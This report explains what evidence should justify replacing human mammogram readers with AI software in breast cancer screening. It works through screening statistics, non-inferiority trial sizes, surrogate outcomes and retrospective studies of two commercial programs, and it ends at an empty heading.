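# What evidence should justify removing the human reader from a human plus AI pipeline

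## What the second reader does, and the steps by which readers are removed

Breast cancer screening means X-raying women who have no symptoms, at regular intervals, to find tumours while they are small. European programmes typically invite women between about 50 and 70 every two or three years. A reader, usually a radiologist, judges whether the X-ray images (mammograms) show signs of cancer. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes the European standard, double reading, in which two readers judge each examination and a third steps in when they disagree. In the United States, usually only one reader judges each examination.

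Neural networks trained on large collections of past mammograms can now take over part of the work. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, tested a commercial one that scores each examination from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. A screening programme chooses the score above which it treats an examination as suspicious. Depending on that threshold, and on what happens to examinations on either side of it, the programme can keep both of its readers, one, or none. Other organisations face the same choice wherever a person checks the output of software, but screening programmes are a good place to ask what evidence should be required before removing a reader, because they have counted their errors for decades.

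### Ten thousand women

Norway's breast screening programme supplies realistic rates for an example. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss the case and call in a third colleague if they cannot agree. Norwegians call this consensus, but this report uses the general term, arbitration. It ends in an all-clear or a recall, which is an invitation to come back for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that in 2024, 7.2 percent of examinations went to arbitration, the programme recalled 3.2 percent of the women, and 0.63 percent turned out to have cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that in 2017–2021 a further 1.8 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed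 after a negative screen and before the next screen was due.

In round numbers, screening 10,000 women produces 20,000 readings. Arbiters review about 700 of the examinations, recall 300 of those women and clear the other 400. Further imaging, and for some women a biopsy, finds cancer in 60 of the 300. The remaining 240 had a false alarm. Over the next two years, 20 of the 9,700 women with an all-clear are diagnosed with breast cancer.

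The usual measures follow directly:

- Recall rate: 300 / 10,000 = 3 percent.
- Cancer detection rate: 60 / 10,000 = 6 per 1,000.
- Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds: 60 / (60 + 20) = 75 percent.
- Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears: 9,680 / (9,680 + 240) = 97.6 percent.

Sensitivity depends on how long women are followed and which cancers are counted. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed women at two London centres for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screening round. On that definition, two human readers had a sensitivity of 48 percent. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*,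 cite reviews in which radiologists who knew the outcome could see 20 to 25 percent of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. At that rate, four or five of the 20 interval cancers would have been visible.

Missed cancers and false alarms cause different harms. In Martiniussen and colleagues' Norwegian data on 487,118 women, invasive interval cancers had a median size of 19 mm, compared with 13 mm for those found at screening, and about 40 percent had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 22 percent. Some of that gap arises because fast-growing tumours are more likely to surface between screens, so it overstates what a better reader could have gained, but it gives an idea of the harm a miss can cause. A false alarm leads to more mammograms, ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. Lång and colleagues cite evidence that the anxiety can last up to three years and that women who have had a false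 alarm are less likely to return for their next screen. False alarms also take up staff time. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023) points out that these assessments need a far larger workforce than reading does.

### Why programmes want fewer readers

Radiologists are scarce, and screening takes 20,000 of their readings to find 60 cancers. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports a 32 percent shortfall of consultant radiologists in the United Kingdom, across all kinds of imaging, and forecasts a 40 percent shortfall by 2030.

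Halving the number of readings saves less time than it might seem, though, because each reading is quick. Hovda and colleagues measured a median of 25 seconds per reading, and for their estimates allowed a generous minute, plus an hour of a radiologist's time for each recall. At those rates, the 20,000 readings in the example take about 333 hours and the 300 recalls take 300. Removing one of the two readers saves 167 hours, but a rise in the recall rate from 3 percent to 4.7 percent would add 167 recalls and cancel the saving. Hovda and colleagues estimate that replacing one reader throughout Norway would free 4.5 percent of the working time of radiologists at the breast centres. That is useful in a country short of radiologists, but it does not justify accepting many additional missed cancers.

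### Three jobs

The obvious job of the second reader is to find disease that the first one missed. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured this on 99,013 Dutch examinations that two radiologists read without seeing each other's verdict. The first reader found 616 cancers. The second added 82, along with 530 more false alarms, in a region that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Norway's figures are similar. There, 23 percent of the cancers found at screening were flagged by only one of the two readers, so dropping a reader at random would lose about half of those, or 11.5 percent of the total, close to the 11.7 percent that the second reader contributed in the Dutch series. In the example, that would mean losing seven of the 60 cancers, and sensitivity would fall from 75 to about 66 percent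 if nothing replaced the reader.

The invasive cancers that only the second Dutch reader caught were more often low grade (59 percent against 40 percent), so some of them might never have done harm. Coolen and colleagues also could not be sure that a radiologist reads the same way without a second reader to catch mistakes.

Human readers also notice when an examination is odd or when nobody can read it properly, though this job gets less attention. Software typically expects four standard images, two of each breast. Warren and colleagues had to exclude 8.7 percent of their 50,000 women because they had implants, more or fewer than four images, or images that needed retaking. These women would still need two human readers, which reduced the saving in readings from 50 to 46 percent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* lists one of the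 exclusion rules for the same Google system, which covers examinations that the first human reader has marked as technically inadequate and so works only if a person has already looked at them.

Sometimes the images never reach the software. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, describe the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, where an old coding error logged mammographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity and kept the images of 4,992 women, 29 percent of the total, from the software. The fault did the women no harm because they were all getting ordinary double reading. Readers may also have information that is not in the images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that readers in Sweden see a woman's biopsy history and any symptom she mentioned at the appointment.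 In the Malmö sample of Lång and colleagues, radiologists recalled one woman because of an enlarged lymph node. She had a 20 mm tumour that did not show on the mammogram, and the software had given her a low-risk score.

The third job is to provide a second opinion that exposes the other reader's errors. British screening units use it for quality control. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* sets out an annual audit of cancers that one reader caught and the other missed. These should make up 5 to 15 percent of all cancers found. A figure outside that range may mean that a reader needs retraining or that arbiters are dismissing too many cancers.

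The feedback a second reader provides can be estimated for a single radiologist. The median Norwegian reader sees about 3,000 examinations a year, including about 18 cancers that the programme finds. At the rates above, the reader misses two of those cancers and the partner catches them, and both readers know within weeks. About five interval cancers will follow from the same year's work. Perhaps one of them will be visible in hindsight, and it can take two years to come to light. Without the partner, only this slower and sparser feedback remains. The second opinion does have to be independent, but across 1.1 million British screens in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the second reader worked without knowing the first reader's decision for only 34 percent of women.

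Software can do the first job but little of the second. As a second reader, it can also do part of the third, because it will disagree with the person who remains. A programme that removes a reader loses all three at once, but most studies report detection and recall rates, which mainly measure the first.

### Five steps

Programmes can remove readers in steps. The table lists the steps in order, with the number of human readings each would leave in the example. The counts assume that software sends 90 percent of examinations to a single reader at step 3 and leaves half of them unread at step 4. They exclude arbitration and the examinations that software cannot process.

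| Step | Who looks at low-scoring examinations | Who looks at high-scoring examinations | Human readings per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software assists two readers | Two people | Two people | 20,000 |
| 2. Software replaces the second reader | One person | One person, and others if that person and the software disagree | 10,000 |
| 3. Software sends low-risk examinations to one reader | One person | Two people | 11,000 |
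| 4. Low-risk examinations go unread | Nobody | One or two people | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| 5. Nobody reads any examination | Nobody | Nobody, until a recalled woman reaches the clinic | 0 |

When software assists the readers, two people still read every examination. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that the programme in Córdoba, where software has supported both readers since March 2021, recalls a woman if either reader wants her recalled. The risk at this stage is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong.

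When software replaces the second reader, only one person reads every case. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tests a design in which the software counts as the second reader only where it agrees with the first, and a second human reads the rest. Disagreements can be numerous; in the London study, arbitrations rose by 53 percent. Which reader is replaced also matters. In the population studied in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, second readers had more experience and found more cancer than first readers, so replacing them with software meant losing the better reader in the pair.

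Sending low-risk examinations to one reader is a form of triage, in which the software's score determines how many people read each examination. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the Swedish MASAI trial sent about 90 percent of its examinations to one reader. Triage takes about as much human effort as replacement, but a person reading the low-risk examinations can know the software's rating before opening the first image, so the two opinions are no longer independent.

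An unread examination is one that the software clears and no person sees. From this step on, no person checks the software's decision to clear a woman, unless the programme randomly selects some of these examinations to be read afterwards. At the last step, the software decides whether to recall each woman. Staff at the assessment clinic would still discover its false alarms, but cancers it missed would be found only as interval cancers or at a later screen.

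Evidence gathered at one step does not carry over to the next, because results depend on how the software and human readers are combined. In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues compared 17 ways of combining one program with human readers, using the same group of 10,889 women. The human workload ranged from 6 percent above ordinary double reading to 44 percent below it, and recalls ranged from 12 percent above to 12 percent below. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, pools three prominent trials but advises against using the pooled result, because the trials "asked different questions". One used software to support a lone reader, another used it to replace one of two readers, and MASAI used it for triage.

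The biggest step is from one reader to none. In a trial like MASAI, a person still reads every low-risk examination, and any cancer the programme finds among them is one that this person recalled. If nobody read those examinations, those cancers would go undetected. Their number can't be worked out from the trial's overall detection rate, so someone has to count them separately, and the counts so far differ. In a Norwegian simulation, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have removed 55 percent of examinations from the readers' work and missed 15 of 688 screen-detected cancers, or 2.2 percent. The same cut in Malmö, with a 2020 version of the software, would have removed 53 percent of examinations and missed 7 of 68 cancers, or 10 percent. A panel of radiologists judged six of those seven clearly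 visible. Of the 60 cancers in the example, about one would be missed at the Norwegian rate and about six at the Malmö rate. None of the Malmö cancers scored 1 or 2, so a stricter cut could have left a fifth of examinations unread without missing any of them, but 68 cancers is a small number to base that decision on.

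## How much data it takes to rule out extra missed cancers

Missed cancers are rare, which makes it hard to measure a change in their number. In the example of 10,000 women screened by two human readers, 20 have an interval cancer. Suppose a programme removes one reader, screens another 10,000 women, and 30 of them have an interval cancer. That is 50 percent more, but the difference is not significant on a standard test (p = 0.16), because chance alone produces a gap of this size fairly often. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from 15 percent fewer interval cancers to 2.6 times as many.

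"No significant difference" would describe this trial accurately but provide almost no evidence of safety. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warns against treating such a result as proof that no difference exists. Smaller trials are more likely to miss a real difference, so a programme that accepted this phrase as proof would favour whoever collected the least data.

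### Superiority and non-inferiority

In a superiority trial, investigators start from the assumption that two methods are equal and claim a difference only if the confidence interval excludes zero. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains that a non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least an agreed amount, the non-inferiority margin, and investigators need enough data to reject that assumption. With a margin of 20 percent on interval cancers, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 1.2 times the old rate. The upper limit in the imaginary trial above is 2.6, far above 1.2, so the trial fails to show non-inferiority.

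A method can pass this test and still be worse. If a very large trial put the new rate at between 1.02 and 1.18 times the old one, the new method would be non-inferior at a 20 percent margin but also demonstrably inferior. Careless conduct can also make a worse method pass. Schumi and Wittes imagine a randomisation so botched that both arms receive the same mixture of treatments, so the trial would very probably "show" non-inferiority. A milder version could occur in screening if the software kept failing and staff went back to double reading in the arm that was supposed to do without it. One protection is to analyse the women both by the arm they were assigned to and by how their mammograms were actually read. Totton, Julious and colleagues (2024), in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, found that only 17 of 114 trials planned both analyses.

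Losses can also accumulate from one trial to the next, which Schumi and Wittes call "biocreep" for drugs and "technocreep" for devices. A programme that removes readers in steps runs this risk. If it compared each new arrangement only with the previous one, three steps that each added 20 percent would raise interval cancers from 20 to 35 per 10,000 women without any step exceeding its margin. Every step therefore needs a comparison with the original double reading.

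### The price of a 20 percent margin

*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* sets out a standard formula for the number of people needed in each arm. In slightly simplified notation:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / D²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the interval cancer rates under the old and new methods, and D is the distance between the true difference and the margin. For a one-sided 5 percent test, z₁ is 1.645, and a method whose true difference equals the margin has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. For 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.842, which means the trial has an 80 percent chance of success if the assumed rates are right.

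If both methods leave 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a 20 percent margin is 0.4 per 1,000, and

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.0004² ≈ 154,000 women per arm.

The table shows how this number changes with the assumptions.

| True effect of the new method | What the trial has to show | Women per arm |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | Less than 20 percent worse | 154,000 |
| No difference | Less than 20 percent worse, with a one-sided 2.5 percent test | 196,000 |
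| No difference | Less than 10 percent worse | 617,000 |
| 12 percent fewer interval cancers | Less than 20 percent worse | 57,000 |
| 12 percent fewer interval cancers | Better than the old method | 403,000 |

Halving the margin, D, quadruples the sample size a trial needs because the formula divides by D squared. The stricter 2.5 percent test is the usual one. Totton and colleagues found it in 61 of the 114 trials they reviewed, and the 5 percent test in 29.

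A trial needs far fewer women if the new method is truly better, because the expected result is further from the margin. This is how the MASAI trial could clear a 20 percent margin with about 53,000 women per arm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the software arm had 0.88 times as many interval cancers, with an upper limit of 1.18. But nobody knows in advance that the new method is better. If investigators planned for 57,000 women per arm and the new method was only as good as the old one, the trial would have about a 45 percent chance of success.

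### How many extra misses are acceptable

Choosing the margin is a value judgement about whether saving radiologists' time is worth the risk of extra missed cancers. A margin of 20% on a rate of 2 per 1,000 would allow up to four extra missed cancers for every 10,000 women screened, or 400 in a programme that screens a million.

A relative margin of 20 percent is at least conventional. Totton and colleagues calculated that as the median in the trials that set their margin as a difference between two proportions. But in 70 of the 114 trials, the new treatment mainly benefited the patient, for instance through fewer side effects, and in 28 it mainly benefited the health service. Removing a reader mostly benefits the service, while the woman carries the risk of a missed cancer. She may benefit from a shorter wait if the programme is short of staff.

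The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, written for drug trials, requires the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds. But Totton and colleagues found no justification in 24 trials whose documents should have contained one. Of the 62 trials that did justify their margin, 30 drew on clinicians' judgement and 20 on patients' judgement. Schumi and Wittes describe investigators who work out the largest trial they can afford and then find reasons for the margin that fits it.

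*Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends asking expert clinicians and patients for the smallest difference that would matter to them. For screening, those asked should include women who attend. Software companies, and departments hoping to save time, have an interest in a wide margin, so the body responsible for the programme should make the final choice of margin before anyone sees the results.

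It should also state the margin as a number of women, because percentages on different scales mislead. In Google's study in the English screening service, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the trial's management group agreed on 5 percentage points of sensitivity. GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, allowed a 10 percent relative loss in cancer detection. Applied to the example, Google's margin would permit the loss of 4 of the 80 cancers and GEMINI's the loss of 6 of the 60 found at screening. A 20 percent margin on interval cancers sounds much laxer than either, but it permits 4 extra misses. (Google's study counted cancers over 39 months, so there the same 5 points stand for more women.)

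Planners also have to decide what margin to use if double reading does better than expected. Suppose it leaves 1.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women instead of 2. A margin fixed at 0.4 per 1,000 then allows a 27 percent increase, while one fixed at 20 percent shrinks to 0.3 per 1,000 and raises the number of women needed to 206,000 per arm. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* advises investigators to specify beforehand the margin they would tolerate at each possible rate.

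### Reading the same mammograms both ways

In a trial with two arms, much of the noise arises because the women in one arm may happen to have more cancers. A paired study removes that noise by applying both methods to the same examinations. Only cancers that one method finds and the other misses then affect the measured difference, and there are few of these when both methods are good.

Comparing two methods on the same women takes far fewer women than comparing them in separate arms. With the formula above, ruling out a 10 percent fall in a detection rate of 6 per 1,000 would take about 205,000 women in each of two arms. De Vries and colleagues planned GEMINI on 65 confirmed cancers, which at the same detection rate means about 11,000 women in total, and expected more than 90 percent power. They assumed that the two methods would agree on 95 percent of the cancers. That leaves only about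 three disagreements, so a few unexpected results could change the conclusion. The study ended up with 106 cancers, which made it less sensitive to such results.

Applying both methods to the same women can show which detects more cancers, but not which leaves more interval cancers. Each woman gets only one final decision, and if either method leads to her recall and treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened if she had not been recalled. Women whom both methods clear can still have interval cancers, but those don't show a difference between the methods. To learn whether a new arrangement leaves more interval cancers in practice, a programme has to use it for some women and not for others.

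### When no missed cancer turns up

For unread examinations, the simplest evidence would be a long run without a miss. If software wrongly clears a proportion p of these women, the chance of seeing no miss among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

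By what statisticians call the rule of three, finding no misses in 300 examinations still leaves open a miss rate of up to 1 in 100. Finding none in 30,000 lowers the upper bound to 1 in 10,000. If half of all examinations went unread by a human, that would mean at most one missed cancer for every 20,000 women screened, a small addition to the 40 interval cancers that occur among them with double reading. A single miss in the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

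The 30,000 women need complete follow-up until their next screen. If half of examinations go unread, a programme would have to screen 60,000 women to get 30,000 with unread examinations, then wait two or three years. Women who move away or drop out of the cancer registry weaken the result, because one or two cancers among them would be enough to overturn a finding of no missed cancers.

The programme is also unlikely to record no misses if it cuts human reading this much. At the rates in the two simulations described earlier, 30,000 unread examinations would include about seven cancers that human readers had caught (Norway) or about 35 (Malmö). Seven misses would put the upper bound on the miss rate at roughly 1 in 2,300. Some women will have a fast-growing cancer between screens whoever reads their mammogram, so the programme has to define a miss before it starts counting. It could count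 every interval cancer, or only those that a panel can see on the earlier images. Having people read an audit sample, a random selection of the unread examinations, gives faster answers but reveals only the cancers those people can see.

### Which outcome to count

Cancer screening is meant to prevent deaths from cancer. The UK National Screening Committee's *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025) lists earlier outcomes that researchers have proposed as substitutes for deaths, known as surrogate endpoints. They include higher detection rates, smaller tumours and fewer late-stage cancers.

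The quickest outcomes to measure also require the fewest women. A programme can calculate its recall rate within weeks and its detection rate within months. At a 20 percent margin and with the rates in the example, a two-arm trial would need about 10,000 women per arm for recalls and 51,000 for detection, compared with 154,000 for interval cancers. But recall rates mainly reflect false alarms, and detection rates can rise while a programme misses more of the cancers that matter.

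Detecting more cancers can leave women worse off because of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A woman with such a cancer goes through surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy and years of worry, without benefiting. Doctors usually can't tell which patients these are, so each one looks like a success. If software found eight slow-growing cancers per 10,000 women that two readers would not have flagged, but missed six aggressive ones that they would have caught, detection would rise from 60 to 62 per 10,000 and the women would be worse off. Taylor-Phillips, Seedat and colleagues (2022), in *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence*, therefore call for data on interval cancers and the kinds of cancer detected, as well as on sensitivity.

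Overdiagnosis has misled researchers before. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) cites trials of chest X-rays in which screening found more lung cancers without reducing deaths. For this reason, it advises against using the number of early-stage cancers as a measure of success. The share of cancers at a late stage is just as misleading, because finding extra harmless cancers lowers it even when the number of late-stage cancers stays the same. In a British trial of prostate screening included in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025), the share of cancers that were aggressive fell by 37 percent in the screened group, but the rate of aggressive cancers did not change. Deaths were only 4 percent lower, a difference that could be due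 to chance.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers software found in MASAI suggest real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but many overdiagnosed cancers would fit the same description. A later fall in interval or advanced cancers would be better evidence, because it would show that at least some of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

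Interval cancers are the most direct measure of what a programme misses, and overdiagnosis at screening doesn't inflate their number. But they leave out slow-growing cancers that a reader would have caught and that are found only at the next screen. Interval cancers also vary in seriousness, so it also helps to count advanced cancers, whether they are found between screens or at the next one.

Researchers disagree about how well late-stage cancers predict deaths. Rebolj and colleagues compared the two across 57 randomised trials of cancer screening and found a correlation of 0.69 overall and 0.79 for breast cancer, where 1 is a perfect match. In a Chinese trial of liver screening, however, late-stage diagnoses fell by almost half but deaths did not fall. Three members of the same team, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy, later questioned the method in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage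 as a surrogate endpoint* (2026). They simulated trials in which screening saved lives entirely by preventing advanced cancers, and the correlation was only 0.61. When they simulated screening that reduced advanced cancers but saved no lives, it was still 0.41. Because these figures are so close, a correlation can't establish that a surrogate works, and the three recommend causal reasoning and supporting studies instead.

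Nobody is going to run a trial large enough to settle the matter by counting deaths. *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* describes a British trial that compared screening with no screening. Its planners wanted 195,000 women for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in breast cancer deaths after ten years, and they recruited 160,921. The effect of removing one reader would be much smaller. Suppose that four extra women per 10,000 have a missed cancer, and that all four cancers go from early to advanced as a result. In the simulations of Sasieni and colleagues, 40 percent of women with advanced breast cancer die of it, compared with 10 percent of those with early disease, so this would mean 1.2 extra deaths per 10,000. A trial would need about 2.8 million women per arm to rule out such an increase, assuming the 33 deaths per 10,000 that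 the British planners expected without screening.

In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee published a position statement on surrogate outcomes in cancer screening trials. According to LabMedica's *Position Statements Outline Evidence Standards for Multi-Cancer Detection Tests* (2026), the committee still regards randomised trials that show fewer deaths as the definitive benchmark. Surrogates such as a fall in late-stage disease can inform its decisions but cannot yet replace deaths as the outcome measured, because there is no reliable way to validate them in screening.

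That standard would block any change if it were applied literally to removing a reader, but there is a good argument for requiring less evidence here than for an entirely new test. Webb and colleagues distinguish new tests from updated versions of proven ones. Bowel screening programmes replaced an older stool test with a newer one without direct evidence on deaths, because trials had already shown that the older test saved lives and the newer one was more accurate and attracted more participants. Similar trials have shown that mammography saves lives. The comparison is weaker if software finds a different mix of cancers than readers do, so data on interval and late-stage cancers are still needed.

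The committee also supports reversible introductions, in which a programme expands in phases while the slower data come in, with criteria for continuing or withdrawing fixed in advance. This approach suits a change in reading better than most changes in medicine, because a programme can return to double reading without new equipment. However, it needs enough trained readers to do so, and they will be hard to find if it has let them go in the meantime.

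## Studies that run the software on archived mammograms

Screening programmes keep their old mammograms, and cancer registries record which of the women later had cancer. Researchers can therefore run software on hundreds of thousands of past examinations, at no risk to the women, and compare its results with the readers' decisions. To simulate removing a reader, they replace that reader's decision with the software's and work out what the programme would have done. This is simple where the software agrees with the remaining reader. Where they disagree, the case would go to arbitration, but if the two original readers agreed, there is usually no arbiter's decision on file. The researchers then have to assume what the arbiter would have decided, and their results depend heavily on how they do this.

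### Every examination in a Danish region

In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023), Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues started with every screening examination in the Region of Southern Denmark between August 2014 and August 2018. They excluded about 5 percent, mostly for inadequate images or follow-up. The remaining 257,671 examinations included 2,041 cancers, of which 1,479 were found at screening and 562 were interval cancers.

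The software was Transpara, a commercial program that scores each examination from 0 to 10. It has no built-in threshold for recalling a woman, so the team tried two. The lower threshold made the software as sensitive as the average first reader, and the higher one made it as specific as that reader.

| Who reads | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate | Arbitration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
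| First reader alone | 63.7% | 97.8% | 2.7% | none |
| Software alone, lower threshold | 63.7% | 96.5% | 4.0% | none |
| Software alone, higher threshold | 58.6% | 97.8% | 2.7% | none |
| Two readers | 73.9% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Software and second reader, lower threshold | 76.2% | 97.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Software and second reader, higher threshold | 74.6% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

On its own, the software did worse than one radiologist and would have had to recall 48 percent more women to find as many cancers. At the lower threshold, it flagged 28 more grade 1 tumours, which tend to grow slowly, than the first reader did, and 19 fewer of the aggressive grade 3 tumours. But a programme without readers has to match double reading, and the software falls much further short of that standard. At the higher threshold, which keeps recalls at today's level, software alone would miss about 12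 more cancers than double reading, out of the 80 in the example of 10,000 women.

Replacing only the first reader looks much better, with sensitivity at least as high as before, but the breakdown by type of cancer is less reassuring. At the lower threshold, software and a second reader found 54 fewer of the cancers detected at screening but 100 more interval cancers. At the higher threshold, they found 66 fewer of the former and 79 more of the latter. The case for replacement therefore depends on whether the women with those additional interval cancers would really have been diagnosed earlier.

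There are two reasons to doubt the results of Elhakim and colleagues. First, they simulated the missing arbitration decisions by assuming an arbiter with the same sensitivity and specificity as the real ones. But the real arbiters had judged cases in which at least one colleague saw something suspicious, and they might well have dismissed cases that only the software had flagged. Second, the team counted a cancer as found whenever the examination scored above the threshold, even if the software had marked the wrong part of the breast. They cite research on an older version of the program, which correctly located only 58 percent of the flagged interval cancers that radiologists had missed or that showed minimal signs.

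To match double reading, the new arrangement needs 54 of the 100 additional interval cancers to be real finds at the lower threshold, and 66 of the 79 at the higher one. If 58 percent were real, the arrangement would just match double reading at the lower threshold, with a quarter more recalls, and would find 20 fewer cancers than double reading at the higher one.

Other errors bias the results against the software. When it flagged a woman whom both readers had cleared, she had no further tests. If a cancer was then found only at her next screen, the study counted the software's flag as a false alarm. Elhakim and colleagues repeated the analysis with cancers diagnosed up to seven years later, and the software then had higher sensitivity than the readers, both alone and as a replacement. But some of those tumours were probably too small to see when the mammograms were taken, or did not exist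 yet. Researchers can't tell from an archive which flags were early detections rather than luck, because that would have required further tests at the time.

A further problem is that Elhakim and colleagues chose the thresholds, to five decimal places, on the same examinations they used to measure the results. Chance has little effect on the choice in a sample this large, but all the images came from one model of Siemens machine. A programme with other machines would have to set its threshold in advance and might not get the same recall rate.

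### The opposite assumption about arbitration

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) avoided both of those weaknesses in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. They ran a program called Mia on 275,900 examinations from three centres in England and one in Hungary, each of which used a different manufacturer's equipment. They had fixed the program's thresholds beforehand on data from other women. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, the company that makes Mia, though an outside research firm carried out the main statistical analysis.

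Every centre met a 10 percent non-inferiority margin on every measure with software as the second reader. In the English centres, sensitivity fell from 86.1 to 83.9 percent and the recall rate stayed at 3.8 percent. In Hungary, sensitivity fell from 88.8 to 87.5 percent and the recall rate dropped from 9.2 to 7.8 percent.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the software could change few decisions in the simulation. When it disagreed with the first reader and no arbitration was on file, Sharma and colleagues used the original second reader's opinion. That reader had agreed with the first in those cases, so the first reader's decision always stood. This limited both the false alarms and the cancer detections that the software could add. It flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, but only 27 of those counted as found. In the Danish study, by contrast, the simulated arbiter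 accepted most of the interval cancers that software flagged.

The two studies therefore give roughly a lower and an upper estimate of what software would add, and the results with real arbiters would probably fall between them. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, arbitrations rose from 3.3 to 12.3 percent of examinations, or from 330 to 1,230 in the example. Even if each arbitration took four times as long as an ordinary reading, the total workload would fall by 30 percent. But archived mammograms cannot show how carefully people would review the cases software flagged if most of them were false alarms. A British study in the ISRCTN trial registry addresses this question.

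More recent archive results are also favourable. *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto) reports a Dutch study in which one reader plus software found more cancers than two readers, regardless of breast density. The study included more than 42,000 women, according to *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025). Results like these make it reasonable to test replacing one of two readers in live screening. The evidence for removing both readers is much weaker, and the Danish figures count against doing so.

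### What an average is worth to one programme

Sharma and colleagues also found that Mia on its own wrongly flagged about 4 percent of cancer-free women in Hungary but 10 to 11 percent in England. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the systematic review from September 2026, gives an idea of how widely such results vary. It pools 14 studies of software reading alone, with 1.2 million examinations, and measures accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen examination with cancer higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

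The pooled AUC is 0.890, with a confidence interval of 0.858 to 0.915 that describes the uncertainty about the average. A programme deciding for itself needs the 95 percent prediction interval, which is the range in which a new study's result should fall. That interval is 0.731 to 0.960.

This range of AUCs makes a large difference to how many cancers the software catches. Suppose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for women with cancer and one for women without, and the threshold flags 10 percent of the women without cancer. Software with an AUC of 0.96 would then catch 71 of the 80 cancers in the example, compared with 54 at an AUC of 0.89 and 27 at 0.73.

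A programme can't tell from these studies where in the range its own results would fall. Neither the year of publication nor how researchers selected the examinations explained the variation. The four European studies averaged 0.928 and those from outside Europe and North America 0.840, but the regions also differed in products, versions and reading practices. The review describes a British regional programme where the manufacturer's threshold would have recalled 48.3 percent of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0 percent, which is still several times the rate of human readers. Testing the software on a programme's own images is therefore a minimum requirement.

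Even a precise AUC would be a poor basis for removing a reader, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no programme would use. Nine studies in the review allow a more useful summary, with a sensitivity of 73.3 percent at a specificity of 92.4 percent. But the reviewers call this result "the average of nine different questions". Some of the thresholds came from the manufacturer, others were chosen to match a human reader, and two were optimised on the test data itself.

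Only three of the 14 studies give an AUC for radiologists alongside the software's. The software's AUC was higher in two of them (0.840 against 0.814, and 0.800 against 0.740) and much lower in the third (0.830 against 0.930). The reviewers rate the certainty of all these accuracy figures as very low. They also found only 18 of the 24 eligible studies in their first pass through the records, and recovered the other six later.

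### Los Angeles and Derby

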